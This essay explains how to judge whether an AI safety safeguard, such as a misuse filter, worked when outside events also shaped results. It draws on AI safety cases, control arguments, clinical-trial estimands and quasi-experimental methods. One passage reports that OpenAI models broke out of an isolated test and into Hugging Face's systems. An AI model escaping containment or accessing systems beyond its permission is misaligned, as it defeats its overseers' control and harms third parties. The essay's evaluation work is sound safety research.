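# Judging whether a safety intervention worked when outside events shaped the result

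## What is a safety case, and what does it leave out?

A safety intervention, or safeguard, is anything a developer does to make harm from a system less likely or less severe. For an AI system, it might be a filter on requests, a change in training or a limit on who gets access. Before release, a careful developer also writes a safety case, which argues that the system, including its safeguards, is safe enough for a stated use in stated conditions. Those conditions often don't hold, which makes it harder to judge afterwards whether a safeguard worked. For example, a partner may misconfigure a network, or the power may fail, and affect the same result the safeguard was meant to improve.

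Suppose a developer sells access to a language model, and some customers use it to write malware and fraudulent emails. The developer adds a misuse filter, a second program that reads each request and blocks those that look like either. Over the next month its staff find fewer incidents of misuse than before, but in that same month a rival releases a similar model with no filter. The filter may have stopped the misuse, or the misusers may have moved to the rival, in which case the count would have fallen anyway. The filter may even have done more than the count suggests, if the rival's launch made people curious about what such models will do and the filter withstood more attempts at misuse than usual. The fall in incidents is consistent with all three explanations, and the safety case doesn't help to choose between them because the developer wrote it assuming an ordinary month.

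### The four parts

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide a safety case into four parts: objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. They also presume that the system is unsafe until someone argues convincingly otherwise.

The objectives are the safety requirements that the developer says the system meets. In an illustrative sketch by Buhl and colleagues, the risk is unacceptable if the system has at least a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. An objective has to concern outcomes, because a system can still do harm even if its design follows a standard and its testers used the best available methods.

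The arguments are a hierarchy of claims that, if true, together imply that the system meets the objectives. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts them into four families. A developer can argue that the system is unable to cause the harm in any realistic setting; that control measures around the system prevent the harm; that the system could cause the harm but reliably behaves as intended; or that AI advisers at least as credible as human judges judge the system safe. The misuse filter belongs to a control argument, because the model can write malware and the developer claims that users can't get past the filter to make it do so.

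Evidence includes test results, expert consultations and reports from outside testers who deliberately attack the system. It must be connected to the claim by an argument. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise a published AI example in which the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no reasoning in between. The filter's developer could make the same mistake by citing a high rate of blocked requests in a trial without explaining why the trial requests resemble the ones real misusers will send.

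The scope sets out where and when the argument holds. Buhl and colleagues include a specification of the system (how the developer trained it, who can access it and which safeguards surround it) and the assumptions, which the case relies on but does not establish. Their sketch allows for a year of expected improvement from better prompting and scaffolding (the software around a model). Once progress uses up that allowance, the developer has to write a new case. Clymer and colleagues likewise tie a case to a "deployment window", a fixed period after which evaluators must reassess.

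Companies' scope statements can be quite narrow. The processes in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* apply to covered models released outside the company. In some cases they also apply to models in internal use, but only for risks that come from getting around oversight. They would not cover another kind of accident with a model that only staff could use.

### Where practice stands

Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, and other dangerous industries followed. Buhl and colleagues report that most practitioners think safety cases work, but that there is little empirical evidence for this. They also note critics who say that a safety case can give false assurance.

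AI developers came to safety cases late. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) discusses Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4. The report was the first safety case from a leading lab on misalignment, the danger that a model acts against its developer's intentions. It took six months, involved hundreds of people and ran to 60 pages. It covered nine representative pathways to catastrophic harm, which left some others without their own analysis.

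OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before the company continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). It describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" that will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or reactors. According to 卜's Chinese-language news report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a colleague from outside the team writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the case, and each of the senior leaders who review it can veto the run. The company must also have a plan ready to pause every affected run if a new problem, such as a security vulnerability, might invalidate the case.

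In November OpenAI followed with *Managing frontier AI risk*, which covers a model's path from research through use by staff to public release. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move, as EconoTimes reported in *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). The main defences during research are isolation and monitoring, while after release the company relies more on the model's own good behaviour, classifiers and investigation after the fact, according to 日本時事新聞's Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Evidence that a model was safe at one stage therefore doesn't automatically show that it will be safe at the next.

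Feakins and colleagues think the AI field has adopted the term "safety case" without much of the method. They say work on AI safety cases concentrates on deployment, while engineers in other fields start a safety case at the design stage and maintain it until the system is retired. The criticism is somewhat too broad, because Buhl and colleagues include an expiry condition and OpenAI's plan to pause runs is a form of maintenance. But it still matters here, because a developer who stops updating its safety case at launch has no routine for noticing, three weeks later, that a rival has changed who is sending the requests.

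### Three ways to fall outside

An outside event is one that affects the result but is beyond the scope of the safety case. An event can fall outside that scope in three ways, which differ in what the developer knew and said beforehand.

The developer may have explicitly excluded the hazard from the safety case. Suppose the filter's safety case says it does not cover theft of the model, and a thief then copies the model and runs it on private machines without the filter. The developer disclosed this gap, but a reader may still ask whether it was entitled to exclude so large a hazard.

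Or the developer may have assumed that the event wouldn't happen. The filter's trial ran when misusers had no comparable model to turn to, and the developer assumed in the safety case that requests would continue to resemble those in the trial. The rival's release made that assumption false. Clymer and colleagues give another example, in which a developer may rely on the claim that companies with permission to retrain the model will follow the terms of service. If one of them doesn't, a premise of the safety case is false.

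The remaining possibility is that nobody thought of the event. For example, a power cut forces the data centre to restart, the machines come back in an unusual order, and requests bypass the filter for some hours. The safety case doesn't mention restarts at all. Some gaps like this are unavoidable. Clymer and colleagues concede that a team of testers is unlikely to think of every strategy for causing harm, and they use the term "black swans" for inputs that are too rare to turn up in testing but common enough to turn up in use.

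Exclusions and assumptions can look alike, and a developer could often write the same hazard as either. A theft would disprove the assumption "Nobody will steal the model" but not the exclusion "This case does not cover theft", which makes no prediction. It is harder to distinguish a hazard that was assumed away from one that was never considered, because a reader can always find some unstated assumption that an unforeseen event broke. The power cut, for example, broke the assumption that all requests pass through the filter, which seemed too obvious to write down. A developer could exploit this after a failure by blaming an assumption that the safety case never stated. An assumption that first appears after the event therefore deserves much less weight than one in the original document.

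Judgements about where the danger lies are especially likely to go unwritten. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that before the summer of 2026 the company concentrated its monitoring on frontier training runs and models in internal use, which it considered the riskiest work. It did not monitor every run in which a model used tools. OpenAI widened the monitoring after its models broke out of an isolated test in July and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

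### If the assumptions hold

Every safety case has a conditional form: if the assumptions hold, the system is safe enough. Write A for the assumptions, H for the harm and t for the highest acceptable risk. The developer then claims that

P(H | A) < t,

that is, the probability of the harm, given that the assumptions hold, stays below the threshold. Clymer and colleagues offer 0.1% over the deployment window as an example of a threshold for catastrophe.

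Only periods in which A holds test this claim directly. Harm in such a period counts against the claim, but one case seldom settles the matter because the claim allows for a small chance of harm. If A fails, the result bears on P(H | not A), about which the developer claimed nothing. So the drop in misuse during the rival's first month does not confirm that the filter is good enough in ordinary conditions, and a rise would not have refuted it. In textbook logic, an "if … then" statement is true whenever the "if" part is false. Relying on that rule here would be a mistake, because it would let a developer prove any system safe by assuming something obviously false.

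Individual requests in the month's logs may be more informative than the total. Suppose the filter let through a plainly worded request for malware, of a kind that was common in the trial. The filter would have had that weakness even without the rival's launch, so it counts against the developer's claim whether or not the assumption about traffic held.

A failed assumption can also discredit the decision to rely on it. The overall risk has two parts:

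P(H) = P(H | A) × P(A) + P(H | not A) × P(not A).

In an invented example, another system has a 0.05% chance of causing harm if the developer's assumptions hold, which is well below the threshold of 0.1%. But the assumptions have a 2% chance of failing, and if they fail the chance of harm is 10%. The case where the assumptions hold contributes 0.049% to the overall risk and the case where they fail contributes 0.2%, for a total of about 0.25%, or two and a half times the threshold. The system is too dangerous to deploy, even though the claim about its risk under the assumptions is true. About four fifths of the risk comes from the case that the developer assumed wouldn't happen. For this reason, Clymer and colleagues want developers to justify their assumptions about the deployment setting before they argue anything about the system's behaviour. One breach of the assumptions doesn't prove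 that the justification was bad, since events with a 2% chance do happen, but it is a good reason to reread it.

### Four verdicts

The question "Did it work?" usually covers four separate questions: whether the safeguard changed the result, whether the safety argument was sound, whether the decision to deploy was reasonable, and whether anyone is to blame. Almost any combination of answers is possible.

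To find out whether the filter changed the result, an evaluator has to compare the month with a counterfactual, the same month without the filter. If every serious misuser left for the rival on its first day, the filter had almost nothing to block and changed almost nothing. Other safeguards can also leave the filter with little effect, even without a rival. OpenAI, for instance, layers its defences so that when one fails, another can prevent the harm, limit it or raise the alarm. In a system like that, any single layer may have made very little difference to a quiet month.

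The safety argument is sound, as the term is used here, if the reasoning and evidence support the conditional claim, regardless of how much misuse the filter actually stopped. If the developer tested the filter on a large sample of real requests and paid skilled attackers to try to get past it, the argument may be excellent even though the filter made no difference that month. The argument is poor if the developer tested the filter only on a few requests that its own staff made up, even if the filter later stops a great deal of misuse.

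Whether the decision to deploy was reasonable depends on what the developer knew or could easily have found out at the time, and on the alternatives. However good the tests were, assuming that requests would stay the same was careless if the rival had announced its launch date weeks ahead, but defensible if the launch came as a surprise, even though the number of incidents would be the same in both cases. A decision can also be reasonable when the argument for it is weak. This model was already on sale, so switching on a filter with little evidence that it worked was probably better than leaving customers without one while the developer improved the safety case.

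A person or organisation is to blame only if they fell short of a duty. Suppose an engineer discovered that the filter misses requests in some languages and left this out of the test report. The managers who approved the filter decided reasonably on the evidence they had. The engineer is at fault, even though incidents fell and perhaps nobody was harmed. 卜 reports that under OpenAI's September guidelines, the senior leaders in charge of a training run are directly accountable for its safety case and for the response to any incident. An evaluator can use such a rule to decide whom to question first, but not to establish that they did anything wrong.

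The difference between blame and causation is clearest when a substitute is available. Clymer and colleagues count a system as the cause of a catastrophe only if the catastrophe would have been unlikely without the system's direct involvement. Suppose the filter fails and a criminal uses the developer's model to do enormous damage, when the rival's model would have worked just as well. Read literally, the definition means the developer's system didn't cause the damage, because the damage was likely anyway. If the criminal had used the rival's model, that model wouldn't count as the cause either. But hardly anyone would consider the developer blameless if it had knowingly left the filter broken.

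## Should the effect be judged with the outside event or without it?

The question of whether a safeguard changed the result can have several correct answers, because evaluators may be comparing different things. An outside event can make those answers differ greatly.

Suppose the developer of the misuse filter randomly splits its customers' accounts into two equal groups and switches the filter on for one of them. It counts misuse incidents in both groups for four weeks. The first two weeks are calm. Then a criminal forum publishes a guide to writing malware with the model, including tips on disguising the requests, and attacks surge for the last two weeks.

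| Period | Incidents without the filter | Incidents with the filter | Prevented | Share prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–2, calm | 10 | 4 | 6 | 60% |
| Weeks 3–4, surge | 50 | 40 | 10 | 20% |
| The real month | 60 | 44 | 16 | 27% |
| Four calm weeks (estimated) | 20 | 8 | 12 | 60% |

Counting all four weeks as they happened, the filter prevented 16 of 60 incidents, or 27%. If all four weeks had been calm and the last two had gone like the first two, it would have prevented 12 of 20, or 60%. The filter therefore prevented more incidents in the real month than it would have in a calm one, because there were far more to prevent, but it prevented a smaller share of them. A developer promoting the filter could quote 16 or 60%, and a critic could quote 12 or 27%, and all four figures would be calculated correctly.

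The 27% is an average of the calm and surge figures, weighted by how many incidents each period would have had without the filter:

(10/60) × 60% + (50/60) × 20% = 27%.

The share of incidents prevented therefore depends on when the forum happened to publish the guide, even though the filter is the same program whatever the date. At the same weekly rates, the filter would have prevented 14 of 40 incidents (35%) if the guide had come out a week later, and 18 of 80 (about 23%) if it had come out a week earlier.

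### Fixing the target effect

Drug trials have long had this problem. A patient may stop taking the drug, start another one or die, and the final measurement then no longer reflects the drug alone. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which writes common guidelines for drug regulators, set out the standard vocabulary for dealing with this in its *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), also called E9(R1).

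ICH asks investigators to settle the target effect, the exact comparison they want to estimate, before they design the trial. Statisticians call this the estimand. It has five parts: the treatment and its alternative, the population, the variable to measure, the handling of events during the trial, and the summary figure that compares the groups. The developer has settled the first three for its filter. It is comparing filter with no filter, on its customers' accounts, by counting incidents over four weeks. But it hasn't decided how to handle the surge, or whether to report a number or a share. Each of these choices has two options, which is why there are four answers above.

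An "intercurrent event" occurs after treatment starts and affects either what a measurement means or whether it can exist. The surge changes what the incident count means. Closing an account in week two affects whether a later count can exist, because a closed account can't have incidents in week three. Lost logs are a separate problem because the incidents happened but staff can't count them. ICH treats this kind of problem as missing data, and investigators can only tell which data are missing once they know what they are trying to estimate.

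### The five strategies

ICH lists five strategies for intercurrent events, each of which answers a different question.

Under the treatment policy strategy, evaluators use all the results, whether or not the event occurred. For the filter, this means estimating how much misuse it prevented in the month as it actually happened, which was 16 incidents, or 27%. An evaluator who just adds up the month's incidents has chosen this strategy, perhaps without noticing. In *Estimands and their Estimators for Clinical Trials Impacted by the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2022), Van Lancker, Tarima and colleagues point out that researchers who leave a trial's target effect unchanged implicitly apply the treatment policy strategy to every event that nobody foresaw.

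With a hypothetical strategy, evaluators ask what the results would have been if the event had not occurred. This gives 12 incidents, or 60%. Evaluators need to specify the scenario, though. ICH's example, "if the patient does not take additional medication", could mean that the medication is unavailable or that the patient doesn't need it. "If there had been no surge" is just as vague. It could mean that no one on the forum wrote the guide, or that the guide was published there but readers weren't interested, and the set of misusers would be different in each case.

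ICH also considers some hypotheticals much more useful than others. It can be important to know how a drug would have done if rescue medication had been unavailable, but rarely how it would have done if patients who quit because of side effects had continued, since intolerance may itself be a sign that the drug fails. I think this is the most useful point in the guideline for anyone judging safeguards. If the filter slows the service so badly that staff switch it off, the developer shouldn't get to report how well it would have worked if they had left it on. The filter caused the switch-off, but had nothing to do with the forum's guide.

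A composite strategy makes the event part of the outcome. For example, a patient who stops a drug because it is toxic counts as a failure. Suppose each group has 1,000 accounts, no account has more than one incident, and staff switch the filter off on 30 filtered accounts that had no incident, after customers complain about blocked work. If either an incident or a switch-off counts as a failure, the filter group has 74 failures (44 incidents and 30 switch-offs) and the unfiltered group has 60, so the filter looks worse than no filter. That is probably unfair, because a switch-off is less bad than a piece of malware. ICH warns that the scores evaluators assign to such events have to reflect the real lack of benefit. The strategy isn't much use for the surge, which hit both groups alike and can't be used to tell how any one account fared.

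While-on-treatment strategies count only what happens before the event. Evaluators would ask how much misuse the filter prevented before the surge, and find that it prevented 6 of 10 incidents. The share is again 60%, but calculating it doesn't require estimating what a calm third week would have looked like. However, the safeguard itself may affect when the measurement ends. A filter that blocks everything for two days and then crashes for good would get a perfect score, because only the two days before the crash would count.

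The remaining strategy, principal stratum, restricts the question to people who would have experienced the event (or would have escaped it) whichever group they were in. In a separate example, account holders can see whether they have the filter, and 40 dabblers and 10 experts in each group consider following the forum's guide. Without the filter, all 50 try, and 20 dabblers and 8 experts succeed. With the filter, only the 10 experts try, and 7 succeed. The filter cut successes from 28 to 7, but the success rate among people who tried rose from 56% to 70% because the dabblers dropped out, so comparing only those who tried would make the filter seem to help criminals. Among the experts, who would have tried either way, the filter cut successes from 8 to 7.

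That last comparison is the principal stratum effect. It is hard to estimate because each person is in only one group, so nobody can observe who would have tried in both. ICH says that estimating it usually takes strong assumptions, but that simply comparing those who actually tried is very difficult to justify.

Evaluators can use different strategies for different events in the same study. Van Lancker and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary two-year trial of a drug for a brain disease. Under a composite strategy, a patient who dies gets the worst possible score. Under a treatment policy strategy, a patient who needs rescue treatment keeps their measured score. If a patient drops out because they moved away from the trial site, the statisticians use a hypothetical strategy and estimate the score the patient would have had on continued treatment.

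### What statisticians advised during COVID-19

The European Medicines Agency's edition of the *ICH E9 (R1) addendum on estimands and sensitivity analysis in clinical trials* (2020) took effect on July 30, 2020. By then, the COVID-19 pandemic was disrupting trials in ways their designers had not planned for. Clinics had closed, drug supplies had broken down and patients were catching the virus.

Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Issues and Recommendations for Clinical Trials Conducted During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, advised investigators to keep the original objective and estimate the drug's effect as if the pandemic had not disrupted the trial. They favoured this approach, called a hypothetical strategy, for most pandemic events. A treatment policy strategy, which uses patients' outcomes regardless of the disruption, would estimate the effect of the drug combined with lockdowns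 and missed doses, and that result wouldn't apply to patients treated after the pandemic.

Van Lancker and colleagues find it less clear that investigators should estimate a drug's effect as if nobody had died of COVID-19, for example in a heart trial that counts deaths. A drug that affects the heart might well affect who survives an infection, whereas it has no bearing on whether a clinic closes.

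Cro, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *A four-step strategy for handling missing outcome data in randomised trials*, describe a choice between estimating the effect in a "pandemic-free world" and in a "world including a pandemic". To estimate the pandemic-free effect, analysts treat results that the pandemic altered as missing, even if they have them. To estimate the effect in a world including a pandemic, they need everybody's results. Cro and colleagues caution that this second effect depends on how much of the trial overlapped with the pandemic and how severe the pandemic was at the time, just as the filter's 27% depends on when the forum published. The choice matters less when the overlap is small. In their example, a trial of steroids in surgery for serious eye injuries, only about 10% of participants were still in follow-up when the pandemic interrupted it.

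"Without the pandemic" is also ambiguous. Van Lancker and colleagues describe three versions, all without clinic closures or other operational problems. In the first, the virus appears partway through the trial and patients can catch it. In the second, every patient joins the trial in a world that has already adapted to the virus. In the third, the virus doesn't exist. The first can help investigators interpret a finished trial, but they couldn't design a new trial around it, because it depends on when the finished trial ran.

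Similar scenarios apply to the filter. The guide might appear halfway through the month while staff keep the filter's rules up to date as planned, it might be common knowledge from the first day, or nobody might ever write it. The 60% figure describes the last scenario. If the guide stays online, that scenario won't recur, and the 20% from the surge weeks may be the better evidence about next year.

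Regulators were more reluctant to recommend a particular target effect. EMA's *Points to consider on implications of Coronavirus disease (COVID-19) on methodological aspects* (2020) asked companies to record deviations from the trial plan and the reasons for them, so that analysts could separate affected data from unaffected data. It recommended the estimand framework for working out the impact. Comments from 31 stakeholders raised, among other issues, whether hypothetical strategies were appropriate for pandemic events. EMA's *Draft responses to stakeholder comments on the Points to consider* (2020) replied that the agency couldn't give detailed advice because the answer would differ from trial to trial.

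The regulators were firmer about when to choose. EMA wanted companies to assess the damage on blinded data, without knowing which patients had received which treatment, and to ask whether the trial could still give an interpretable result rather than whether it would succeed. *FDA offers statistical guidance for trials impacted by COVID-19* (Mezher, 2020) reported that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) told companies to settle changes to the main analyses before locking the database. The agency also warned that changes made after seeing results for each treatment group could introduce bias. The filter's developer would face the same risk, because staff who have seen both 27% and 60% can easily find respectable reasons for leaving out the surge.

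This advice can apply beyond the pandemic. EMA notes on its current guidance page, *Implications of coronavirus disease (COVID-19) on methodological aspects of ongoing clinical trials*, that the guidance can still apply to other major disruptions, such as the war in Ukraine. FDA's *Considerations for the Conduct of Clinical Trials of Medical Products* (2023) covers hurricanes, earthquakes and military conflicts as well as outbreaks. In it, FDA asks companies to list every participant the disruption affected and describe how.

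### Which effect suits which decision

A developer deciding whether to keep a safeguard needs to know its effect in the conditions expected next, which probably won't match either the real month or the calm month. Suppose the developer expects 50 weeks of operation, five of them with surges like this one. At the weekly rates in the example, accounts without the filter would have 350 incidents and accounts with it would have 190, so the filter would prevent 160, or 46%. The number of incidents prevented is more useful here than the percentage, because the developer has to weigh it against what the filter costs to run and how many honest customers it annoys.

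The choice of conditions can even change which of two safeguards prevents more incidents. A hypothetical alternative filter that stops 40% of incidents in calm weeks and 30% in a surge would have prevented 19 incidents over the real month, compared with the original filter's 16. In a calm month, it would have prevented only 8, compared with the original's 12. If s is the fraction of weeks with a surge, the original prevents an average of 3 + 2s incidents a week and the alternative prevents 2 + 5.5s. They are equal when s is 2/7. The original is therefore the better choice for a developer who expects fewer than two surge weeks in seven, and the alternative is better for one who expects more. The month's data aren't enough to determine how often surges will come.

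A regulator judging harm done should use treatment policy. With the filter on, 44 incidents happened, and the people harmed during the surge were harmed as much as those in the calm weeks. The filter prevented 16 more incidents in the month as it actually happened. ICH also gives regulators a practical reason to accept treatment policy, because it may still give a reliable and relevant estimate when the alternatives can't. In that case, ICH recommends also presenting the more clinically relevant effects and their limitations. A safety regulator could likewise report the 60% next to the 27%, with the reasons for doubting the 60%.

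The hypothetical effect is usually the right one for a reviewer testing the safety argument, because the developer's claim was conditional. If the safety case claims that the filter stops at least half of all misuse as long as attacks stay at their usual level, the relevant figure is the 60% from the calm weeks, not the 27%. This holds only if the condition was in the original safety case. ICH similarly warns that changing the target effect partway through a trial can make the trial less credible.

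Leaving out the surge also has a drawback, because the 60% then comes from only 14 incidents. If the filter did nothing, and each incident was equally likely to fall in either group, a split of 10 to 4 or better in the filter's favour would still occur about 9% of the time. The reviewer can reasonably call the results from the calm weeks encouraging, but they don't prove that the filter stops half of all misuse.

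### The objection to hypothetical effects

Critics of the hypothetical effect can point out that the developer saw only two calm weeks and assumed that two more would have looked the same. Perhaps misusers were learning to get round the filter all along, in which case some of the fall from 60% to 20% would have happened without any guide. Data from the real month can't completely rule this out, because nobody observed weeks three and four without the guide. Cro and colleagues acknowledge that every method of analysis relies on some assumption about missing results, which analysts can't verify without those results. ICH likewise accepts that observations from before an event can inform a hypothetical effect "only under strong assumptions".

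Defenders reply that some of these assumptions are plausible. The usual one is that data are "missing at random", meaning that whether a result is missing is unrelated to what it would have been, once analysts account for what they did observe. Meyer and colleagues thought this often plausible for gaps caused by the pandemic, since a lockdown closes a clinic to all patients, whether they are doing well or badly. The assumption is similarly plausible for the filter if the forum picked the guide's date for unrelated reasons, but much less so if it wrote the guide because some members had just discovered how to beat the filter.

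Analysts can also find out how wrong an assumption would have to be before the conclusion changed, which ICH calls a tipping point analysis. Cro and colleagues describe one way to do such a check, in which analysts make the missing results better or worse by a chosen amount and repeat the calculation. Suppose the unfiltered accounts would have had 10 incidents in a calm second fortnight, as they did in the first, and let x be the number with the filter. The share prevented over four calm weeks is then

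(20 − 4 − x) / 20.

The developer's estimate uses x = 4, which gives 60%. The claim that the filter stops at least half of all misuse is fragile, because only three extra incidents would raise x to 7 and lower the share to 45%. The weaker claim that the filter helps is much more robust. Even if the filter had stopped nothing in the second fortnight (x = 10), it would still have prevented 6 of 20 incidents, or 30%.

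Some of the doubt can also be tested. If misusers were steadily learning, the filter should have done worse in week two than in week one, and it should keep getting worse in later calm weeks. The treatment policy estimate of 27% describes one month well, but using it to predict the next month still means assuming another surge of about the same size.

I find this reply convincing for the surge example, where half of the month was calm. It would fail if the surge had filled all four weeks, because there would be no calm results to extend, and the 60% could come only from a model of how the filter ought to behave. Van Lancker and colleagues advise choosing another target effect when plausible assumptions can't support a reliable estimate. In that case, the developer should report that the filter stopped 20% of incidents during a surge and that its effect in calm conditions is unknown.

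## How can an effect be measured when something else changed at the same time?

In 1955, 324 people died on Connecticut's roads, the highest toll of the decade. Two days before Christmas, Governor Abraham Ribicoff announced that drivers would lose their licences for 30 days after a first speeding conviction, 60 days after a second, and indefinitely after a third. He threatened not to reappoint judges who were lenient with speeders. The state suspended 5,398 licences for speeding in the first half of 1956, up from 231 in the same months of 1955. Road deaths fell to 284 in 1956, and Ribicoff said that saving forty lives made the programme "definitely worthwhile".

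Ribicoff compared traffic deaths in 1955 with those in 1956. The filter's developer could compare a random half of its accounts with the other half, but Ribicoff had no randomly chosen group of drivers who were exempt from the crackdown, so anything else that changed between the two years might also explain the fall in deaths. Campbell and Ross (1968) examined six rival explanations in *The Connecticut Crackdown on Speeding*.

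"The Connecticut Crackdown on Speeding" considers several other possible explanations for the fall in the state's traffic deaths in 1956. One is a coincident event, which the paper calls "history". The weather in 1956 might have been unusually dry, or that year's cars unusually safe, though the paper finds neither very plausible. Another is a gradual trend that had already begun, such as better roads and medical care. Publicity about the 1955 death toll might have made people drive more carefully. Officials might also have changed how they counted deaths. Recorded suicides in Prussia, for example, jumped by 20% between 1882 and 1883, when the national civil service took over the records from local police. Yearly counts also vary by chance.

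The remaining explanation, regression to the mean, weakened Ribicoff's claim the most. A record year for deaths is usually partly bad luck, so the next year is likely to be better whatever the governor does. This is a particular problem when the bad year prompted the action. Campbell and Ross thought it plausible that the deaths of 1955 had caused the crackdown, in which case deaths would probably have fallen in 1956 without it. For the same reason, a developer that rushes out a filter after its worst month for misuse will probably see misuse fall even if the filter does nothing.

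Campbell and Ross then looked at the nine years from 1951 to 1959. The fall in 1956 was less than half the size of the rise the year before, and barely larger than the falls in 1952, 1954 and 1958. They also compared Connecticut with New York, New Jersey, Rhode Island and Massachusetts. Death rates fell in all four in 1956, and Rhode Island's fell by more than Connecticut's. But over the next three years Rhode Island's rate rose while Connecticut's kept falling, and the gap between Connecticut and its neighbours widened. Regression to the mean could explain the fall in 1956, after a bad year, but it doesn't plausibly explain why the gap grew for three more years.

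They concluded that the crackdown may have worked but that there was "no unequivocal proof" of it. By the start of September 1956, 194 people had died, against 195 at the same point in 1955, and Ribicoff's officials began to point out that deaths were rising nationally and that people in Connecticut were driving more. Those were better comparisons than the one Ribicoff had started with, but the officials turned to them only when the raw count stopped looking good.

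### The rival model and the sister product

The nine-year comparison is an example of an interrupted time series. An analyst fits a line to the results from before the safeguard, extends it past the start date and measures how far the later results depart from it. One simple version is

Y = a + bt + cD + d(t − T)D,

where Y is the number of cases in month t, T is the month the safeguard starts, and D is 0 before T and 1 from then on. The old trend is b, the immediate jump is c, and d is the change in the trend. The method rests on the assumption that the old trend would have continued, and that nothing else which matters happened at T.

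Suppose the developer switches its filter on for everybody in the same month that a rival releases a similar model, and misuse falls from 120 cases a month to 60. A before-and-after comparison would credit the filter with preventing 60 cases. If misuse had been rising by 5 cases a month, extending that trend would give 125 cases, and the estimate would be 65. But both estimates include any effect of the rival's release, and a longer history of the same product can't separate that effect from the filter's.

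A comparison group can help separate the effect of an intervention from that of an outside event. *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference* (Shadish, Cook and Campbell, 2002) describes a study of new driving laws in San Diego and Arizona. Traffic deaths fell there after the laws changed in 1982, while El Paso, which had no relevant law change, had no comparable shift at those times. A national event, such as a jump in petrol prices, should have affected deaths in El Paso as well.

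The filter's developer has a sister product without the filter, where misuse fell from 100 cases to 70 in the month of the rival's launch. Under a method called difference in differences, the developer subtracts the sister product's fall from its own:

(120 − 60) − (100 − 70) = 30.

The two products don't have to start with the same number of cases, but the developer has to assume that, without the filter, cases would have fallen in both by the same number or by the same percentage. The sister product's cases fell by 30%. If the filtered product's cases would also have fallen by 30% without the filter, they would have gone from 120 to 84. They fell to 60, so on that assumption the filter prevented 24 cases.

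| Method | Cases expected without the filter | Actual cases | Prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before and after | 120 | 60 | 60 |
| Subtract the sister product's fall | 90 | 60 | 30 |
| Apply the sister product's 30% fall | 84 | 60 | 24 |

Whether to use subtraction or percentages depends on how the rival drew misusers away. If a single gang was producing 30 cases a month on each product and then moved to the rival, both products lost 30 cases and the answer is 30. If each misuser was equally likely to leave, whichever product they used, the larger product lost more cases and the answer is 24. The developer may be able to tell from account records, or from how the two products' case counts moved together in the past. Suppose a police operation once cut the sister product's cases from 100 to 80. A fall from 120 to 100 on the main product would favour subtraction, and a fall to 96 would favour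 percentages. However, chance alone typically moves a count of that size by about 10, so one such episode would be very weak evidence for either method.

Chance is a bigger problem than the choice between 30 and 24. If cases arise independently, the standard error of the 30 is √(120 + 60 + 100 + 70), or about 19. The 95% interval then runs from roughly −7 to 67, so the filter may have had no effect. With six months of data on each side of the launch and the same monthly averages, the interval would narrow to about 15 to 45. It should be wider, though, because one busy gang can account for dozens of cases, which means cases are not fully independent.

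### Other ways to build a comparison

The subtraction and percentage methods disagree only because the two products started at different levels. Synthetic control avoids this by weighting several comparison products so that their average matches the filtered one. Suppose a second sister product fell from 140 cases to 104. The average of the two sister products then falls from 120 to 87, and both methods give an estimate of 27 cases prevented. In practice, analysts choose the weights to match many earlier months rather than one. They have to assume that the weighted average would have kept tracking the filtered product if the filter hadn't launched, and that the filter didn't affect any of the comparison products.

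Analysts can check the result by pretending that each comparison product got the filter and repeating the calculation. If several of them show "effects" as large as 27, the original result is weak evidence that the filter worked. Campbell and Ross report a similar analysis by the statistician G. V. Glass, who also estimated an effect for each of Connecticut's four neighbours. Connecticut's was larger, at a significance level between 0.05 and 0.07. Simply ranking the five states couldn't have reached that significance level, since any one of them has a one in five chance of ranking first by luck.

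In a randomised rollout, chance decides which accounts get the filter first. The rival's launch should then affect accounts with and without the filter about equally, so the evaluator doesn't need to have noticed it. The main assumption is that giving the filter to one group doesn't change what happens in the other. If every account will eventually get the filter, the developer can roll it out in random order and compare accounts that have it with those still waiting.

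A staggered rollout is harder to analyze once most groups have the filter, because only groups still waiting for it make a safe comparison. Suppose the filter prevents 10 cases in a group's first month and 20 in its second, because staff keep tuning it. Group A gets the filter a month before group B. In B's first month with the filter, cases fall by 10 in both groups, so an analyst who subtracts A's change from B's will wrongly conclude that the filter had no effect.

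A group without the safeguard also helps test predictions. Suppose a classifier flags accounts that are likely to produce malware, and staff warn the owners. If the warning works, the flagged accounts behave well and the classifier seems to have been wrong about them. Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2026), in *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention*, work out when simply pooling results from both groups of a randomised trial would lead an evaluator to pick the worse model. They reweight the results from the group that got the intervention so that evaluators can use them without this bias.

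Evaluators can also look at an outcome that the safeguard couldn't have affected, such as fake product reviews, which the filter ignores. If fake reviews generated with the same product fell by 30% in the month of the rival's launch, that supports the view that about 30% of misusers left. If they didn't fall, the sister product may be a poor guide. This check assumes that the rival attracts fake reviewers as much as it attracts malware writers, and that the filter has no effect on reviews. A gang that produces both might close its accounts once the filter blocks its malware. Reviews would then fall because of the filter, and the developer would wrongly attribute the drop to the rival.

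Researchers already use several of these methods to study AI products. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) combines an interrupted time series, difference in differences and synthetic control to study an AI writing feature. The researchers split the time series at the date when the platform began testing the feature on some users, because six months of testing came between the period without AI and the full launch. The three methods gave consistent results about how the petitions' language changed.

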